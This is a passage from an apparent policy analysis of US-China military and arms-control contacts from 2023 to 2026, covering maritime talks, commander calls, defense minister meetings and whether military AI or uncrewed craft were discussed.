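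The American accounts have also become much shorter. Those from 2024 run to several paragraphs and quote the head of the delegation. The May 2026 account (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2026) is two sentences long, and its sentence on the purpose of the talks repeats the one in Heraldez's text from six months earlier word for word, so accounts like this are poor evidence of what the officers discussed.

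China's accounts changed too. *China, US militaries highlight value of good communication* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the navy's statement on the May 2026 session included the usual protest against "close-in reconnaissance and harassment". The statement on the November session, in China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026), contains no protest and describes the exchange as "candid, pragmatic and constructive". The tone was probably milder because Trump was meeting Xi in Shenzhen on the second day of the session. Chinese officers may still have protested during the session itself.

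### What the figures on intercepts show

The talks are meant to reduce dangerous encounters, so the obvious test is to compare the number before and after. Clark's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety* reports that the Pentagon recorded more than 180 "coercive and risky" intercepts of American aircraft between 2021 and 2023, more than in the previous decade. That would be seven or eight a month over two full years.

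There is no matching figure for the period after the talks resumed, but officials have reported a decline without quantifying it. In January 2024, two US defense officials told CNN that unsafe intercepts had eased. Before the Honolulu session in April, a senior military official spoke of "a reduction in unsafe behavior" by Chinese aircraft and vessels over several months.

The improvement therefore began before the maritime talks, so they cannot have caused it. The dates fit a political explanation better. Beijing may have decided around the time of the Woodside summit to calm relations with Washington, and as part of that policy told its pilots to keep their distance and agreed to restore the meetings. The official who reported the reduction described the talks only as a chance to keep the trend going.

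The improvement applied mainly to American forces. The officials who described it also said that China was still acting "very dangerously" toward Philippine operations in the South China Sea. If the PLA had become more careful in general, it would presumably have been more careful around Philippine boats too.

The figure of 180 also has weaknesses. American officials decided which intercepts counted as risky, and China would dispute many of them. The figure covers only aircraft, and it does not include the total number of American flights or Chinese intercepts. If the United States flew a third fewer patrols, the count could fall by a third even if Chinese pilots behaved exactly as before. The figure also does not separate crewed aircraft from drones, which would have been useful here.

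China measures success differently. Its navy said both delegations agreed in November 2025 that the talks had helped front-line forces deal with each other "more professionally and safely". The American account of that session neither includes nor contradicts this claim. It may well be true, but without a count of incidents after 2023, nobody outside the two governments can check it.

### Why Washington wanted the commanders to talk

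A theater commander can change how ships and aircraft operate the same day, without waiting for the next round of maritime talks. The head of Indo-Pacific Command has no single Chinese counterpart, so Washington sought contact with the commanders of both the Southern Theater and the Eastern Theater, which faces Taiwan.

Admiral John Aquilino, who took over Indo-Pacific Command in 2021, asked for both. In March 2023 he said the request had been pending for "just over a year and a half", according to The Washington Times (2023). It was about a year old when Pelosi went to Taiwan, so the 2022 freeze cannot explain the lack of a reply. Defense News' *US, Chinese commands in Pacific aren’t talking, says Indo-Pacific boss* (2023) reported that the two defense ministers had agreed in November 2022 that the contact should happen, but Aquilino still had no reply four months later. Air & Space Forces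 Magazine's *China Shows ‘Concerning Lack of Interest’ in Talks, DOD Says* quoted him telling lawmakers that he had been asking during his "entire time" in the job.

Aquilino left the post in May 2024 without having held the call. His successor, Admiral Samuel Paparo, spoke by video with General Wu Yanan of the Southern Theater Command on 9 September 2024 (the morning of 10 September in China), almost ten months after the Woodside summit.

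Reporters disagreed about whether such a call had happened before. CBS News, in *U.S. and Chinese military commanders hold rare phone call*, called it the first in several years. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. and Chinese Military Leaders Meet to Defuse S. China Sea Tensions* said the commanders responsible for the South China Sea had never held direct talks before. The Maritime Executive may be right, since Aquilino's account rules out an earlier call from 2021 onward and China's Woodside readout did not mention resuming the calls.

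*Readout of Commander U.S. Indo-Pacific Command call with PLA Southern Theater Commander* (Smith, 2024) gives the American account of the call. Paparo cited several unsafe encounters between the PLA and American allies and said the PLA was obliged to follow international law. He urged it to reconsider "dangerous, coercive, and potentially escalatory tactics" in the South China Sea and beyond. Chinese ships had rammed Philippine vessels and hit them with water cannon that summer. The readout nonetheless describes the exchange as "constructive and respectful". Paparo hoped it would be the first of many, including with other PLA theater commands.

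*Chinese, US theater commanders hold video call* (Jiang, 2024) relays a brief statement from China's defense ministry. The ministry said that the call carried out what the presidents had agreed and that the two sides had an in-depth exchange on issues of mutual concern, but it did not name any of the issues.

### The commanders since the first call

The known later contacts were meetings, not calls. Wu flew to Hawaii later in September 2024 for a conference of Indo-Pacific defense chiefs, where he and Paparo continued their conversation, according to Defense One (2024). Wong, in the *South China Morning Post*, noted that it was the first time the PLA had sent its South China Sea commander to the United States since the freeze. Introducing Paparo that November, a host at Brookings (2024), a Washington think tank, said the two men had been cordial and had not avoided difficult issues.

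The other half of Aquilino's request took two more years, until Paparo met General Yang Zhibin, the Eastern Theater commander, at the same annual conference in Victoria, Canada, on 31 August 2026. U.S. Pacific Command, which had returned to its pre-2018 name, called it their first in-person meeting in its *Readout of Adm. Samuel J. Paparo’s Meetings* (2026). They discussed open communication between senior leaders and safe conduct between their forces. China's Ministry of National Defense said only that Yang's delegation had held bilateral meetings with representatives of the United States, France, Singapore and other countries.

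In November, Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reviewed the year's military contacts, listing Yang's trip and the crisis communications group but no call between commanders.

Commanders meeting at a conference have months to prepare, and either government can cancel if relations worsen. A call soon after a collision, by contrast, would require the PLA to let a general speak to an American before Beijing had decided on its own account of what happened. The call between Paparo and Wu showed that the video link between the two headquarters works, but they spoke at an agreed time about general concerns, so it also did not test whether the PLA would allow a call soon after a collision.

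### Whether uncrewed craft ever came up

No published account of the six maritime sessions, the 2024 call or the commanders' two meetings mentions AI, autonomy or uncrewed craft. This rates as "no public trace" on the scale used for the other channels.

The absence is some evidence of what the maritime talks covered, because the accounts come from both governments and span almost three years. But the delegations could easily have discussed a drone without outsiders learning of it. The "typical cases" might include one, as might the Chinese complaints about close-in reconnaissance, since the United States uses uncrewed aircraft for that work. The Chinese side also said in both November 2025 and November 2026 that the officers had discussed topics for the following year, but it has not published them.

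Even a confirmed discussion of drones would not by itself show that the talks covered AI, because a sailor can steer an uncrewed boat by remote control without AI. The subjects begin to overlap when the boat chooses its own course, because the officers would then need to ask how its software responds to another ship.

### A ship meets a vessel with nobody aboard

Suppose an American destroyer is heading north at 15 knots on a clear day in the South China Sea. A Chinese uncrewed boat, about 15 meters long, is approaching from the destroyer's left, heading east at the same speed. They are three and a half nautical miles apart and will reach the same point in ten minutes. The destroyer calls by radio and gets no answer.

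Most of the collision regulations apply as usual. Under Rule 3, a vessel is any craft used or usable for transport on water, so a boat of this size should qualify. Under Rule 7, the destroyer's crew must watch the boat's compass bearing and assume a risk of collision if it barely changes while the distance shrinks. When two power-driven vessels cross, Rule 15 requires the one with the other on its right to keep clear, which here is the uncrewed boat.

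Rule 17 then requires the destroyer to hold its course and speed. Its captain may maneuver once it is apparent that the other vessel is not giving way, and must do so when that vessel can no longer prevent a collision by itself. With a crewed ship, a short radio exchange would show whether anyone had noticed the danger, but here the captain has to judge from the boat's movements alone. He can sound five short blasts, the signal for doubt about another vessel's intentions, but this helps only if the boat has a microphone and software that recognizes the signal. After that he should turn right, away from the boat. The regulations do not require a radio conversation at any stage, so the destroyer can avoid the collision without one.

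Other rules assume that somebody is on board. Rule 5, which U.S. Navy (2005) quotes in a training manual for lookouts, requires every vessel to keep a lookout "by sight and hearing" and by all other available means. Cameras and microphones might satisfy this rule, or it might require a person, on board or watching remotely. The manual described a trained human eye as "far superior to the most sophisticated equipment". Rule 2 requires the precautions of ordinary seamanship, a standard based on what experienced sailors do.

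The rules on communication are the hardest to apply to uncrewed boats. The 2014 memorandum and the code on unplanned encounters rely on ships identifying themselves and stating their intentions. An uncrewed boat that approaches a ship fast on a steady bearing and ignores the radio may have a faulty control link or may be attacking. The collision regulations cannot help the ship's captain tell which, and he has less than ten minutes to decide whether to open fire.

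It is also unclear whether the boat counts as a warship. The law of the sea defines a warship as a ship commanded by a commissioned officer, with a crew under military discipline. Lawyers can argue that an officer ashore commands the boat and that its remote operators are its crew. A navy that wanted to treat the boat as equipment could argue that it has no crew because no one is aboard.

### The drone that China took in 2016

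The two navies had already disputed that status once. On 15 December 2016 the USNS *Bowditch*, an American survey ship with a civilian crew, was recovering two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines. Gliders are slow, unarmed drones, and these were measuring water temperature and salinity. A Chinese navy ship that had been following the *Bowditch* launched a small boat and took one of the gliders.

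The glider could not answer a radio call, but the *Bowditch*, which had launched it, radioed the Chinese ship to ask for it back. The Pentagon said that the Chinese ship acknowledged the message and ignored the request. Radio contact with a crewed ship nearby was not enough, because the two sides disagreed about what the object was.

Washington called the glider a sovereign immune vessel, meaning that no other state had the right to seize it. China's defense ministry said that its sailors had picked up an unidentified device to protect passing ships and learned only afterward that it was American. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the radio exchange. The ministry also complained about American reconnaissance in waters facing China, much as it does now after the maritime talks. China returned the glider on 20 December, near where it had taken it.

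The rules of behavior, then two years old, gave little guidance because they cover how military ships and aircraft approach each other, and neither side had made a dangerous approach. The collision regulations also gave little guidance, since a small glider that carries only sensors may not be a vessel under Rule 3. The two governments settled the matter in five days through diplomatic and military contacts, but they did not resolve whether a navy may pick up the other side's drone.

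### What an added rule would have to say

The destroyer's problem and the *Bowditch*'s problem are different, and a useful addition to the memorandum would have to cover both. It would need at least these parts:

- Coverage. The rules apply to any uncrewed craft that either military operates, whether or not it counts as a warship or a vessel.
- Identification. A craft on the surface shows a light or broadcasts a signal that marks it as uncrewed and gives its nationality.
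- A person to call. Each side names a duty officer who can answer for its craft within a few minutes, and gives the other side a working frequency or number.
- Behavior without contact. A craft that loses its control link, or receives a call that it cannot answer, does something predictable, such as slowing down and keeping clear.
- Recovery. Neither side picks up the other's craft unless it is an immediate danger to shipping. A side that does so reports it at once and returns the craft.

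Each part has a drawback for somebody. Submarine hunters and survey teams often want their drones to go unnoticed, which a broadcast signal would prevent, so the identification rule would probably have to exempt underwater craft. If every drone kept clear whenever it lost contact, an opposing ship could jam its link and herd it in any direction. The behavior rule is also the one that depends on software, and neither navy would welcome questions about how its boats make decisions.

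Beijing would particularly object to the recovery rule because it would protect the American survey drones that Beijing wants out of nearby waters. But Chinese drones also end up in other countries' waters. In 2020 an Indonesian fisherman found a glider that closely resembled a Chinese model, and the PLA would presumably prefer to get such drones back.

The two militaries could negotiate any of this without a new forum. They added the air annex to the memorandum ten months after signing it, and every autumn officers at the maritime talks consider topics for the following year. According to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026), they agreed in Shanghai on the 2027 agenda, although China Military Online reports only that they exchanged ideas about it.

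## Contacts between defense ministers and senior leaders

Officers at the maritime talks could draft a rule on drones, but someone much more senior would have to approve it. Since the Woodside summit, senior American and Chinese leaders have discussed military matters several times, by video and in person, and spent much of that time on how their forces should communicate. No known account of these contacts from either government mentions AI, so all of them rate as "no public trace". The absence of AI is more informative for some contacts than for others, depending on who was speaking and how much each side published.

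### Who can speak for the PLA

The US defense secretary is in the chain of command, between the president and commanders such as the head of Indo-Pacific Command, while China's defense minister commands no forces. The Central Military Commission runs the PLA, with Xi as chairman and the vice chairmen directly below him. The minister's main job is to represent the PLA to foreign governments. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) called the post "largely ceremonial".

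Dong Jun, a former head of the Chinese navy, is in a weaker position than his predecessors. He became defense minister in December 2023 without a seat on the Central Military Commission, where Wei Fenghe and Li Shangfu had both served below the vice chairmen. He can deliver a message from the commission and take back an answer, but he cannot order a theater commander to take a call.

Two other Chinese posts matter more than the defense minister's for military decisions. The chief of the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations, is the counterpart of the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. A vice chairman of the Central Military Commission outranks both the chief and the minister. Beijing has not always included the minister in top-level meetings. At a 2017 summit between Trump and Xi, the only PLA official present was the Joint Staff chief, according to Wang and Wei in the *South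 China Morning Post*.

This limits what a meeting of ministers can achieve on a subject as new as military AI. Dong could read out a position the commission had already approved, but he probably could not negotiate a different one.

### What each side reported

| Contact | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and Liu Zhenli, video, 21 December 2023 | Avoiding miscalculation; restarting the policy talks, maritime talks and theater commander calls | Equality and respect; Taiwan; the South China Sea |
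| Austin and Dong, video, 16 April 2024 | Ukraine, North Korea, the South China Sea and Taiwan | Building trust; Taiwan; the South China Sea |
| Austin and Dong, Singapore, 31 May 2024 | Chinese drills around Taiwan; freedom of navigation; theater commander calls; crisis communications | American support for Taiwan; military relations becoming more stable |
| Sullivan and Zhang Youxia, Beijing, 29 August 2024 | Taiwan; the South China Sea; Russia's defense industry; avoiding escalation in cyberspace | Taiwan as a red line; an end to arms sales |
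| Hegseth and Dong, video, 9 September 2025 | No wish for conflict; the US will protect its interests in the region | Mutual respect; no use of Taiwan to contain China |
| Hegseth and Dong, Kuala Lumpur, 31 October 2025 | Balance of power; Chinese activity in the South China Sea, around Taiwan and toward US allies | More policy-level dialogue to build trust |
| Hegseth and Dong, Kuala Lumpur, 1 November 2025 | Military channels to "deconflict and deescalate" | None known |
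| Hegseth and Dong, Beijing, May 2026 | None known | Military ties; issues of mutual concern |

### The first calls after Woodside

General Charles Q. Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, held the first of these talks with General Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department. China had no defense minister that day, and Dong was appointed eight days later. Brown asked for the meetings that the presidents had already agreed to restore, and most of them took place within nine months. The exception was a meeting between an American commander and the Eastern Theater commander, which did not happen until August 2026.

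Austin's call with Dong the following April was his first conversation with a Chinese defense minister since late 2022. He and Li had only shaken hands, at a conference in Singapore in 2023. *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (Robertson, 2024) described the call as the highest-level military contact to resume. The call seems to have produced little beyond the resumption of contact.

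A US defense official told Robertson and other reporters that Beijing had asked for nothing in return for the talks and that Washington was offering nothing. Isaac Kardon argues that Beijing treats the return of military contacts as a concession to be traded. By April 2024, China was apparently no longer asking for anything in exchange, but it may already have got what it wanted at Woodside, a summit that Xi could present at home as a success.

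The two ministers first met in person six weeks later, at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a yearly security conference in Singapore. China had just held large drills around Taiwan after a new president took office there, but the meeting still went ahead, which was an improvement on August 2022. Each minister complained about the other side's conduct. Austin welcomed the plan to revive the crisis communications group and said that theater commanders would speak in the coming months, which they did in September.

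The absence of AI from the Singapore meeting is more notable because diplomats and technology officials from both countries had held their first government talks on the subject in Geneva on 14 May, just over two weeks earlier. Austin or Dong could easily have mentioned those talks or asked what they meant for the armed forces, but neither side's account suggests that they did.

### Sullivan's meeting with the vice chairman

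Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met a more powerful officer that August: General Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman of the Central Military Commission and the highest-ranking officer in the PLA. No American national security adviser had met a vice chairman since 2016. Sullivan commanded no troops, but he could speak for the president, and Zhang could give orders to the PLA.

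In its account of Sullivan's meeting with Zhang, the White House said the two sides were planning a call between theater commanders. Admiral Paparo and General Wu held the call 11 days later. Washington had been asking for such a call for about three years, so the timing suggests that Zhang's support mattered. But officials were already planning the call before Sullivan arrived, so Zhang may only have confirmed it.

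Sullivan's meeting with Zhang is also the best evidence from the senior contacts of how the two governments divided subjects between defense and diplomatic talks. On the same trip, Sullivan held long talks with Wang Yi, China's foreign minister. The White House listed AI safety and risk among the subjects of those talks but did not mention AI in its account of the meeting with Zhang. It published both accounts within days, so a general habit of leaving AI out of readouts cannot explain the difference.

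Sullivan had much less time with Zhang than with Wang and may have kept to the most urgent military disputes, but he did raise cyberspace, so his agenda went beyond ships and aircraft. The most likely explanation for AI's absence is that Sullivan saw it as a subject for diplomats and Zhang did not want to add it.

### The refusal in Laos

In November 2024, Dong declined the Pentagon's offer of another meeting with Austin, at a gathering of Asian defense officials in Vientiane, Laos. According to Robertson, a senior American official said Beijing had cited US arms sales to Taiwan as the reason. China's defense ministry then publicly blamed the United States, saying Washington could not harm China's interests over Taiwan and expect normal exchanges.

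In late October, the United States had announced two possible arms sales, one of air defense systems for as much as $1.16 billion and one of radars for as much as $828 million. The American official doubted that these sales were the true reason, pointing out that Beijing had previously cited sanctions, the balloon and Pelosi's visit as reasons for not talking.

Other meetings that month give his doubt some support. Chinese officers hosted the maritime talks in Qingdao from 6 to 8 November, after Washington had announced the same sales. Xi met Biden in Peru on 16 November, days before the gathering in Laos. If the sales were serious enough to rule out a meeting with Austin, it is odd that they disrupted neither of those meetings. But Beijing may have singled out the ministers' meeting because it could protest visibly by cancelling it while sacrificing little. Austin had only two months left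 in office, and the working-level talks could handle anything a meeting with him would have settled.

Another possible explanation is that Dong stayed away for personal reasons, but the evidence for this is weak. A week after the refusal, the press reported that Chinese investigators were looking into him for corruption. The Foreign Ministry dismissed the reports, and Dong kept his job.

Whatever the cause, the refusal removed an obvious opportunity to discuss military AI. The two presidents had just affirmed in Peru that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and their defense ministers could have discussed what that meant for the forces that operate those weapons. The meeting might still have achieved little, because Ely Ratner said American officials had met "explicit refusal", even at the secretary's level, when they tried to discuss China's military modernization.

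### From "serious concerns" to "never been better"

Dong did not speak to Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, until September 2025, almost eight months into Trump's second term. They spoke by video call, which The Washington Times (2025) described as good, frank and productive. The Pentagon then asked for a meeting in Kuala Lumpur, where both men would attend a conference of Southeast Asian defense ministers and their partners. Several weeks later, a senior official said the Pentagon was "still waiting to hear back". Hegseth expected the meeting to happen but warned that it could fall through.

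The ministers met on Friday 31 October, the day after Trump and Xi held talks in South Korea. Beijing may have delayed its answer to see how those talks went; it had linked military contacts to the political relationship before. The ministers spoke for about 75 minutes, according to Bloomberg's *Hegseth Voices Concern Over China’s Naval Activity Near Taiwan* (2025). The Pentagon's statement, which The Washington Times (2025) quoted at length, focused on Hegseth's "serious" concerns about Chinese activity near Taiwan and in the South China Sea. Hegseth also called the meeting "good and constructive", Reuters reported, and said that discussions with the PLA would continue.

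By Sunday Hegseth's tone was very different. He announced that he had spoken to Dong again late on Saturday and that relations between the two countries had "never been better", according to AP's *US and China agree to set up direct military communication channels*. He said they had agreed to "set up" channels between their militaries and that more meetings on the subject were coming soon. Hegseth was probably matching Trump's warm language after the summit, since neither government had become much less worried about the other's forces in two days.

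The announcement also made the agreement sound newer than it was. The Standard's *US seeks to reboot military channels with China after Trump Xi meet* pointed out that such channels had existed for years, although the two sides had sometimes stopped using them. Beijing did not immediately comment on the second conversation. In its account of the Friday meeting, Dong asked for "policy-level dialogue" to increase trust and reduce uncertainty. Hegseth wanted the forces to be able to deal with an incident, whereas Dong wanted to discuss the policies that, in Beijing's view, cause incidents.

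Both got part of what they asked for. The policy talks took place six weeks later, and the crisis communications group met in November 2026. The planned memorandum on crisis communication may be the closest thing to the channels Hegseth announced. The only clearly new line the governments have agreed on since then is the AI incident channel, which is not military.

### Hegseth in Beijing

Hegseth traveled to Beijing with Trump in May 2026. He was the first US defense secretary to visit China since Jim Mattis in June 2018, according to Park (2026). He was also the first to accompany a president on a state visit there since the two countries normalized relations in the 1970s, according to The Star's *Will US defence strategy architect Colby pave the way for Hegseth’s China visit?* (2026).

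Hegseth had come almost directly from a Senate hearing on a record $1.5 trillion defense budget. In hearings on that budget, several American officials had called the PLA their main rival and said that deterring China was the main task of US forces in the region. Beijing still received him, although in November 2024 it had refused, over much smaller sums, to let Dong meet Austin. This suggests that the state of relations between the presidents matters more to these contacts than any particular grievance.

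When the visit began, it was still unclear whether Hegseth would see Dong, according to The Star's *US defence secretary joins Trump on China trip in rare diplomatic move* (2026). Two weeks later, Chinese defense ministry spokesman Jiang Bin told a regular news conference that the two had exchanged views on military ties and issues of mutual concern, according to *Chinese, US defense chiefs discuss military ties during Trump visit* (Jiang, 2026). His wording could describe a formal meeting or a conversation at a banquet.

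The visit is one of the more plausible occasions for AI to have come up. Before it began, Wang and Wei reported that the defense side was likely to discuss nuclear weapons and military communication. A conversation about nuclear weapons could have led to the role of AI in controlling them. But the report was a forecast, and the Chinese statement is too general to confirm that the two men discussed nuclear weapons at all.

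One of the sources in The Star expected a more substantial meeting to follow, with the United States sending a military delegation at "deputy secretary level", several ranks above the officials who lead the policy talks. The newspaper linked the plan to Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief. Such a delegation would have been senior enough to discuss nuclear forces or AI as matters of strategy, but it is not clear that it ever went. The Pentagon team at Beijing's Xiangshan Forum in September was much more junior, led by the principal director for China.

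At the end of May, Dong skipped the Shangri-La Dialogue for the second year running, and China sent military experts and scholars instead. Hegseth told the conference, "I wish my counterpart was here", and said he hoped they would meet elsewhere, according to Citizen Digital's *Pentagon chief says US seeks 'stable equilibrium' with China in Asia*.

During his visit to Washington in September, Xi himself asked for regular military dialogue to prevent crises, as Geo News' *Xi calls for regular military dialogue with US to prevent crisis* (2026) reported. His request carries more weight than similar statements from Dong because Xi chairs the commission that decides whether the PLA takes part. The visit also produced the AI Dialogue, so Xi supported military talks and AI talks in the same week without publicly connecting them.

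### Whether the November visits took place

On 6 November 2026, Stephen Orlins told a maritime conference in Sanya, Hainan, by video that Hegseth and Paparo might soon visit China. Orlins heads the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American nonprofit with good contacts in both capitals. The Russian state outlet Sputnik relayed his remarks from the *South China Morning Post* in *媒體：美防長與印太司令或很快訪華* (2026). Sputnik added that Paparo would be the first head of American forces in the Pacific to visit China since 2015.

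A week later, a journalist asked China's Ministry of National Defense about the visits. The spokesman, Chen Xi, neither confirmed nor denied them, saying only that the two defense establishments were coordinating on "dialogues at different levels". This could mean that officials were still arranging the trips or that they had agreed on nothing.

The obvious occasion for Hegseth to meet Chinese officials was Trump's trip to the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. *Trump Asia trip* (Stanton, 2026) noted that Hegseth was not on the White House's published list of officials traveling with the president. Garret Martin of American University suggested to Stanton that the White House might have left out a military representative to avoid raising tension. That is possible, but Hegseth's presence in May had not caused any visible trouble.

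Dong's own schedule is better evidence that Beijing was not expecting Hegseth that week, since a government preparing to receive the American defense secretary would be very unlikely to send its own minister to Europe. Dong was in Italy on 16 November, according to China Military Online's *Chinese Defense Minister visits Italy* (2026). On 19 November, while Trump was in Shenzhen, Dong held talks in Britain with Defense Secretary Wes Streeting, as China Military Online's *Chinese Defense Minister holds talks with British Counterpart* (2026) reported.

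Neither point rules out a separate visit later in the month, and Paparo would not have needed Dong as his host. Still, there was no public sign by early December that either man had gone, so probably neither had. The ministers' absence from Shenzhen may also help explain why the memorandum remained unsigned, since they would have been natural signatories.

The two reports from Europe also show how little detail to expect from Chinese accounts of such meetings. In both, Dong discussed relations between the militaries, the international situation and issues of common concern or interest. The ministry used nearly the same words for his exchange with Hegseth in May. The absence of AI from its accounts of the Chinese–American contacts is therefore very weak evidence by itself that AI was not discussed. The longer American accounts from 2024 are more informative.

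### What the dismissals changed

Xi has removed many of the PLA's most senior officers since 2023, mostly over alleged corruption. Two of China's three defense ministers since 2022, Wei and Li, have received suspended death sentences, according to Beijing Bulletin's *China reduces its footprint at Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026). In January 2026, China's defense ministry announced that Zhang and Liu were under investigation.

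Turnover most clearly affected the contacts in late 2023, when China had no defense minister for two months. Austin had no counterpart to speak to, and the first senior call after the Woodside summit was between Brown and Liu. Each replacement also meant starting again with someone new. Trump added to this problem when he dismissed Brown in February 2025. By early 2026, neither Brown nor Liu, who had reopened senior contacts, was available to continue them.

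Beijing Bulletin suggested that the fate of Wei and Li might help explain why senior Chinese figures no longer come to Singapore, either by choice or because they are not allowed to. This fits the last two conferences but not the rest of Dong's calendar, since a minister who could travel to Italy and Britain was presumably free to travel to Singapore. Beijing may simply prefer the conference it hosts to one where American officials and their allies dominate the discussion.

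The dismissals also did not stop contacts in general. American and Chinese officers met in Honolulu four months after the announcement about Zhang and Liu, and Hegseth had been in Beijing two weeks before the meeting. The bureaucracy evidently kept arranging meetings while the commanders above it changed.

The dismissals probably did more to discourage discussion of new subjects. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear has good reason to keep to approved language in front of foreigners. Approved language already exists for routine subjects such as Taiwan and aerial reconnaissance. For military AI, someone senior would have to decide what a Chinese delegation could say, and perhaps answer for that decision later.

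Zhang and Liu were the two commission members whom senior Americans had reached in 2023 and 2024, and either could have helped make such a decision. Dong has outlasted both, so Hegseth has had the same counterpart since he took office. However, Dong became defense minister without a seat on the commission, which commands the PLA.

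## The 2023 arms control consultations and their suspension

US diplomats were also well placed to raise military AI with China, because the State Department bureau that runs the arms control consultations was leading the US campaign for international norms on the technology. But the two sides have held only one formal round of consultations since 2018, in November 2023, and in July 2024 Beijing suspended discussion of another.

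### Why diplomats run this channel

The military channels mostly concern what ships, aircraft and commanders do when the two forces are close to each other. The arms control consultations concern how many weapons each country is building, when it would use them, and what limits or warnings it might accept. Treaties already cover much of this, and foreign ministries usually handle treaties.

The diplomats do not control the weapons they discuss. Bonnie Jenkins, Biden's under secretary of state for arms control, told senators that American nuclear forces and their command systems were "largely the province" of the Pentagon and the agency that builds US warheads. Her answer appears in *The Future of Arms Control and Deterrence* (2025), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's record of a May 2024 hearing. China's nuclear forces answer to the Central Military Commission, so a Chinese diplomat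 would probably need the PLA's permission to discuss AI in nuclear command.

The consultations also require more disclosure than the military talks, because a government cannot explain a nuclear buildup without revealing something about its strategy. Two navies can agree on a safe distance between ships while keeping their war plans secret. In 2023 the Pentagon estimated that China had about 500 warheads, while the United States had about 3,700. American officials argue that openness about nuclear forces makes both sides safer. China has some reason to disagree, because uncertainty about its smaller arsenal makes those weapons harder to destroy in a first strike.

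Neither side expected to negotiate a treaty. A few days before the 2023 meeting, the White House said the meeting would not resemble the formal arms reduction talks Washington had held with Russia, according to The Diplomat's *China-US Nuclear Arms Control Talks*.

### The meeting in Washington

Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, met Sun Xiaobo, head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, on 6 November 2023, nine days before the Woodside summit. Accounts differ on when the previous round took place. Kuramitsu places it in Beijing in 2018, while American officials told reporters there had been none since the Obama administration. Kuramitsu and the officials may have been counting different kinds of meeting.

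Stewart later said that the United States had deliberately brought an "interagency group" so that experts could answer Chinese questions. Such a delegation would normally include the Pentagon when the subject is nuclear weapons, but neither Stewart nor Jenkins named the agencies. In *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024), an interview with the magazine of the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, Stewart said that the Chinese side also brought officials from different agencies "to a certain degree", but did not say whether any came from the PLA.

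The fullest list of topics is in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023). It has these items:

- the Non-Proliferation Treaty
- cooperation among the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognizes
- nuclear security
- non-proliferation and export control
- compliance with the conventions on biological and chemical weapons
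- security in outer space
- "regular arms control", which is almost certainly a loose translation of the Chinese term for conventional, or non-nuclear, arms control

The Chinese text does not mention AI. Kuramitsu, The Diplomat and Reuters quoted long passages of the State Department's statement. Those passages do not mention AI either, and deal mainly with nuclear transparency and reducing risk, including in outer space.

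The absence of AI is stronger evidence than most omissions that the subject was not discussed, because the Chinese list is long and specific and extends well beyond nuclear weapons. Both governments also mentioned AI openly at Woodside the following week, so neither treated it as too sensitive to name. The diplomats could still have discussed it under another heading, most likely cooperation among the five nuclear-weapon states, because the United States, Britain and France had already committed themselves to human control of nuclear weapons and wanted China and Russia to do the same. But neither side has said that they did, so AI in the November consultations is rated "no public trace".

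Lewis (2023), in *China–US talks offer optimism at bleak time for arms control*, published by the think tank Chatham House, wrote that AI in nuclear decisions would be an important part of the separate dialogue between Biden and Xi. She suggested more traditional steps for the diplomats, such as a joint stand against nuclear testing and better explanations of each side's modernization plans.

The meeting seems to have had fairly little substance. A senior American official called it constructive because it had happened, but would not call it substantive because that word "implies more of a back-and-forth than occurred". The official told reporters that the Chinese delegation had said little about China's nuclear forces or doctrine, according to Reuters' *US says China reveals little in arms control talks*. Stewart was more positive in the interview five months later, noting that both sides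 had asked questions in their first round of talks in several years, though many of the American questions had gone unanswered.

### What the United States proposed

The American side asked questions and also gave the Chinese a paper on managing crises and reducing risk. Officials later described three proposals, according to *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024).

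The first was for each country to notify the other before launching a ballistic missile. Countries test such missiles regularly, and advance warning makes the other side less likely to mistake a test for an attack. Stewart called this a minimal step and noted that China already had a similar agreement with Russia. Beijing therefore could not easily object to the idea in principle, although it might still have objected to such an agreement with Washington.

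The second was a crisis hotline. The two countries already had one, but China had refused to take an American call on it during the balloon incident, as Lewis noted. Another line would have helped only if China had been more willing to answer it.

The third was "space deconfliction", which usually means sharing enough information about satellites to prevent collisions and keep either side from mistaking a routine maneuver for an attack.

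None of the three proposals to China concerned AI. In *The Future of Arms Control and Deterrence*, her prepared testimony for the May hearing, Jenkins (2024) listed three measures for all five nuclear-weapon states: crisis communications, launch notifications and a commitment to keep a "human in the loop" in the command and use of nuclear weapons. The first two were also among the proposals to China, but the third proposal to China concerned space rather than human control.

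| Proposal | Made by | Where | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launch notification | United States | Talks with China; the five-power group | No substantive Chinese reply |
| Crisis hotline | United States | Talks with China; the five-power group | No substantive Chinese reply |
| Space deconfliction | United States | Talks with China | No substantive Chinese reply |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | United States, with Britain and France | The five-power group; public appeals | Xi joined Biden in a statement in November 2024 |
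| No first use of nuclear weapons | China | Publicly, to all five powers, in February 2024 | Washington was not "entertaining the idea" |

The paper is not public and the lists overlap, so it could have included a line on human control. But officials described its contents several times and never mentioned one. Washington was probably pursuing the commitment through the five-power group because it wanted Russia to join too, and because Britain and France had already made it.

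By the time of the hearing, China had not replied to the paper. When Senator James Risch asked whether Washington had heard anything since November, Jenkins answered, "No, we have not heard anything." Stewart said the Chinese delegation had made no proposals at the meeting.

### The appeal of May 2024

On 2 May 2024, the State Department publicly appealed to China to promise that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. Paul Dean, the second-ranking official in Stewart's bureau, told reporters at an online briefing that the United States, Britain and France had made that promise. "We would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation," he said. He added that one would be very welcome "in a P5 context", meaning among the five nuclear-weapon states, according to a Reuters report carried by The News International.

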